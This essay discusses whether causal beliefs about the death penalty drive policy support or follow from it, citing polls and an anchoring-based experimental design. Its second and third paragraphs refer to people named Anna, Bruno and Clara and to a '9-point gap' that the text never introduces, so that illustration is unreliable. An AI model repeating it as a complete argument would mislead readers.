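Supporters of a policy nearly always expect better results from it than opponents do. In a 1973 poll that Vidmar and Miller cite, 76% of supporters of the death penalty thought it more effective than a life sentence, compared with 29% of opponents. The gap could arise because believing the death penalty is effective leads people to support it, because supporting it leads them to believe it is effective, or because something else causes both.

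These explanations can produce the same poll results but different responses to new evidence. Suppose one town contains only people like Anna and Bruno, and another only people like Clara and Bruno. In both towns, everyone who supports harsh sentences believes in strong deterrence and everyone who opposes them doubts it, so a pollster would find the same perfect correlation. If new research then convinced both towns that deterrence is weak, support would disappear in the first town, but nobody would change sides in the second, because people like Clara would still think offenders deserve harsh sentences.

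The problem is worse if Clara believes in deterrence only because she thinks offenders deserve punishment. If she stopped caring about what offenders deserve, she would also stop believing in deterrence and would agree with Bruno. Her view of what offenders deserve would then account for the whole 9-point gap between them, with her causal belief as a mediator.

Party loyalty could also shape both causal beliefs and moral verdicts. In the 2026 Pew survey, 55% of Republicans and 25% of Democrats said that the death penalty deters serious crime, and 85% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats said that it is morally justified, a gap of 30 points on each question. The widest gap was on a factual question. Oliphant and Cerda report that 77% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats said that Black and White people are equally likely to receive a death sentence for similar crimes. Perhaps each party's voters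 have looked at different evidence, or perhaps they have adopted their side's beliefs. Fear may play a similar part, since Vidmar and Miller describe research suggesting that people who fear crime come to see punishment as more effective.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher randomly assigns the information people receive, but they don't randomly assign what people believe. If support for a policy doesn't change, people may have rejected the message, or they may have accepted it and found it irrelevant. If support does change, the message may have worked in some other way, such as by making opposition to the policy sound respectable. It helps to measure the belief as well as support for the policy, as Hopkins and colleagues did with beliefs about the size of the immigrant population.

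*Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) proposes using anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just considered, to change beliefs without giving people new information. Before asking for estimates, researchers randomly give some people a high number and others a low one, so the two groups should otherwise be the same on average. For example, if the high number raises the average estimate by 10 points and the average donation by $2, each one-point rise in the estimate adds about 20 cents to the donation.

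In a first round of experiments, this approach reproduced an earlier finding about donations and people's beliefs about what others do. It failed with a study of economic expectations because the anchors were too low for the estimates people already had in mind. The effect calculated from the anchors also differed from the plain correlation between belief and behaviour, which suggests that the correlation partly reflected other influences.

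None of those experiments concerned moral views, but researchers could try the method on deterrence. They might ask some people whether an execution prevents more or fewer than one murder, and others whether it prevents more or fewer than 20, then ask everyone to estimate the number and say whether they support the death penalty. The calculation would be valid only if the anchor affected support solely by changing the estimate. This would be hard to ensure, because a question that mentions 20 murders may make people think about victims, and some might then want harsher punishment whatever they believe about deterrence.
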